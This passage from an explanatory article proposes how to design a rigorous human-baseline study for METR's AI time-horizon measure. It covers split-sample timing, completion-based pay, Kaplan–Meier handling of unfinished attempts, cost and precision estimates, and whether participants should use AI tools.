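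The human side of the comparison has the same gap, because METR's baseliners worked without colleagues or a manager. Even an accurate measurement of their horizon would leave out much of how people complete long tasks.

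## What study would measure a human horizon properly?

A proper study would time one group to set the task lengths and score a separate group on the same tasks. The second group would have ample time and no better-paid task to leave for. With 30 tasks of 40 hours each, the second group could work up to 9,600 hours, almost four times the 2,529 hours behind METR's original scale. The study would measure the horizon only to within about a factor of two, but it could show clearly whether people succeed less often on tasks that take a full working week.

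Kwa and colleagues list "more rigorous human baselining" among the improvements they hope for. According to METR's January note, the original study did so little of it because building tasks and timing people "were both super expensive".

### Two groups and the right tasks

Researchers would recruit one pool of people and split it at random. They would use one half's completion times to set the task lengths, and the other half's successes and failures to calculate the horizon. This would remove most of the circularity, because a slow person's failure would no longer lower the estimated length of the task they failed. Researchers would also assign tasks at random within each field. This would prevent a bias that METR's assignments may have had, and that ErnestScribbler could not test for, in which stronger people get harder tasks.

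Both groups need the same background. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, includes estimates of how long each fix takes an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues gave four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes to baseliners without that preparation, who took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. A week of debugging a complex system does count if each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier work.

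Tasks of that length often have no automatic test of success, so experts have to grade them. When METR graded fixes to its own code, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91%, but contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. The graders should therefore know the project. They also shouldn't know who produced the work.

### Pay, time and reasons for stopping

Each person would get one assigned task and no other paid work in the study. This would remove the incentive to drop long tasks, which METR's baseliners had.

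The pay should reward finishing, however long it takes. For example, anyone who succeeds could earn 80 hours' wages, even if they finish in 30 hours, while anyone who fails earns half the hourly rate for the time they worked. At $100 an hour, success pays $8,000 and 80 unsuccessful hours pay $4,000. Someone who succeeds then earns nothing extra by working slowly, someone who guesses carelessly risks losing the larger payment, and someone who is stuck still has a reason to try for another day. This also makes cheating more tempting, so researchers would have to record people's screens, as METR does.

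An 80-hour limit gives people twice the typical time for a 40-hour task. In the earlier worked example, where everyone would finish eventually, 84% finish within twice the typical time. If far fewer than 84% succeeded, some people probably could not do the task at all. METR's eight-hour pay limit made it impossible to tell these people from those who were just slow.

METR's baseliners sometimes gave up for unclear reasons, so researchers would also record why each person stopped. They should decide in advance how to treat each reason. An attempt would be censored if it ended because of illness or a broken computer, which don't reflect ability, but would count as a failure if the person ran out of ideas. People may prefer to say that they were interrupted than that they ran out of ideas, so someone who has watched the recording should classify the attempt.

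### Keeping the unfinished attempts

The Kaplan–Meier method, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each attempt for as long as it lasted. Unlike the survival analysis in the earlier example, it doesn't assume that completion times are log-normal. It estimates the share of people who have not finished by time t as

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every finishing time up to t

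where n is the number of people still working just before that time and d is the number who finish at it. A person who leaves early counts in n until they leave.

Suppose six people attempt a task with an 80-hour limit. Four finish, after 20, 30, 50 and 70 hours. One falls ill after 35 hours, and one is still working at 80.

| Hours | Event | Still working just before | Multiply by | Share not finished |
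|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One person finishes | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 30 | One person finishes | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 35 | One person falls ill | 4 | – | 67% |
| 50 | One person finishes | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 70 | One person finishes | 2 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 80 | Time runs out for one person | 1 | – | 22% |

The unfinished share first drops below half at 50 hours, so that is the estimated median time. METR's method would use only the four successful times and give a task length of 38 hours.

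The estimated chance of finishing within 80 hours is 78%. It would be 67% if the person who left at 35 hours had run out of ideas instead of falling ill, because they would then count as unfinished for all 80 hours.

The table also gives success rates for shorter limits, such as 33% within 40 hours, but people who knew they had only 40 hours might work differently. Six attempts are too few for a reliable estimate. A full study could combine all its attempts by dividing each person's hours by the length of their task. If some people could never finish, the curve showing the share of attempts still unfinished would level off above zero.

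### What it would cost

The scored group would have 120 people, four for each of the 30 tasks. At up to 80 hours each, they would work at most 9,600 hours in total. If everyone could finish eventually and times varied as in the earlier example, the average attempt would last about 44 hours and the total would be about 5,300 hours. People who can't do their task would push the total towards the maximum. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, wages under the pay scheme above would be at most $480,000 to $960,000.

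The group that sets the task lengths could be smaller. METR found a spread of 0.78 between people's times, so the average of two people's times would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7 for any one task. Across 30 tasks those errors would mostly cancel, leaving the average length off by about 10%. Two people per task would take 4,800 hours, bringing the total to 14,400, nearly six times the hours in METR's original human work. These figures exclude the work of building and grading the tasks.

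### How precise it would be

If half of 120 independent attempts succeed, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/120), or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 41% to 59%.

METR's formula converts this into an interval for the horizon. It sets the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon, t is the task length and β is the slope. A 59% success rate means odds of 1.43, so with the human slope of 0.535, the horizon is about twice the task length. The horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to 80 hours.

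The interval is wide because human success changes slowly with task length, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. With a slope of 1, the multiplier would be 1.4. Reducing the multiplier to 1.5 at the human slope would take about 330 attempts, or up to 26,000 hours.

Attempts at the same task are not fully independent, because a hard task is hard for all four people who try it. If results on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the 120 attempts would contain as much information as 63 independent ones. The standard error would rise to 6.3 points, and the horizon would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction. Giving one person several tasks would widen the interval further, so the study should use 120 different people.

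The success rate would still be informative. METR's fitted human curve predicts about 15% success on 40-hour tasks, whereas the rate would be 84% if everyone would finish eventually. Even a standard error of 6.3 points is small enough to distinguish the two.

Since all the tasks have the same length, the study couldn't measure the slope. The 0.535 comes from the METR data that the study is meant to improve on. Adding 30 ten-hour tasks, each attempted by four people with a 20-hour limit, would take at most 2,400 more person-hours and let researchers estimate the slope.

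### What METR did in 2026, and what to publish

METR's tests already needed longer tasks at the start of the year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The human times for the longer tasks in METR's November update are estimates, according to Newsroom America.

METR also tried a substitute for timing people on long work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), METR compared the costs of human and AI improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said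 most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, so a record of only the successful improvements would miss most of the work.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, describe the testing conditions and report important differences between the human and AI tests. Those without a human baseline should explain why and justify whatever they compare the AI results with instead.

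A horizon study should also publish how long every attempt lasted and why it ended, so others can account for differences between people. When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in METR's human times, the intervals for AI horizons widened by 14%.

### Should people be allowed to use AI?

METR excluded HCAST attempts in which people used prohibited AI tools from its human baseline, but few software engineers now work without AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median researcher at OpenAI spent an estimated $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, about twice the daily pay of a Google engineer at the salary Kwa and colleagues use for comparison. OpenAI is an extreme case, but independent developers also rely on these tools.

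METR (2026) ran into this problem in an experiment with 57 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose more than 800 of their own tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

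Assigning tasks would stop people from withholding them, but people could still refuse to join or quit partway. Those who agreed to work without AI might be the people who benefit least from it. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay would suit a horizon study, but shorter experiments would not, because its tasks take a week or more.

Letting participants use AI would change what the study measures. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.61, would complete about a third of 40-hour tasks on its own. A person who passed those tasks to this agent would do about twice as well as METR's human curve predicts. If the people whose times set the task lengths also used AI, tasks would get shorter with every better model, and human time would no longer be stable enough to be a useful unit.

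The length-setting group should therefore work without AI. Half of the scored group could do the same, while the other half uses one fixed version of an agent. Researchers should assign participants to the two halves only after the participants agree to accept either, and should count anyone who then refuses to work without AI as having quit.

With 60 people in each half, only a difference in success rate of about 18 percentage points or more would be statistically significant. Scoring the agent alone on the same tasks would show whether people add anything to what it can already do.
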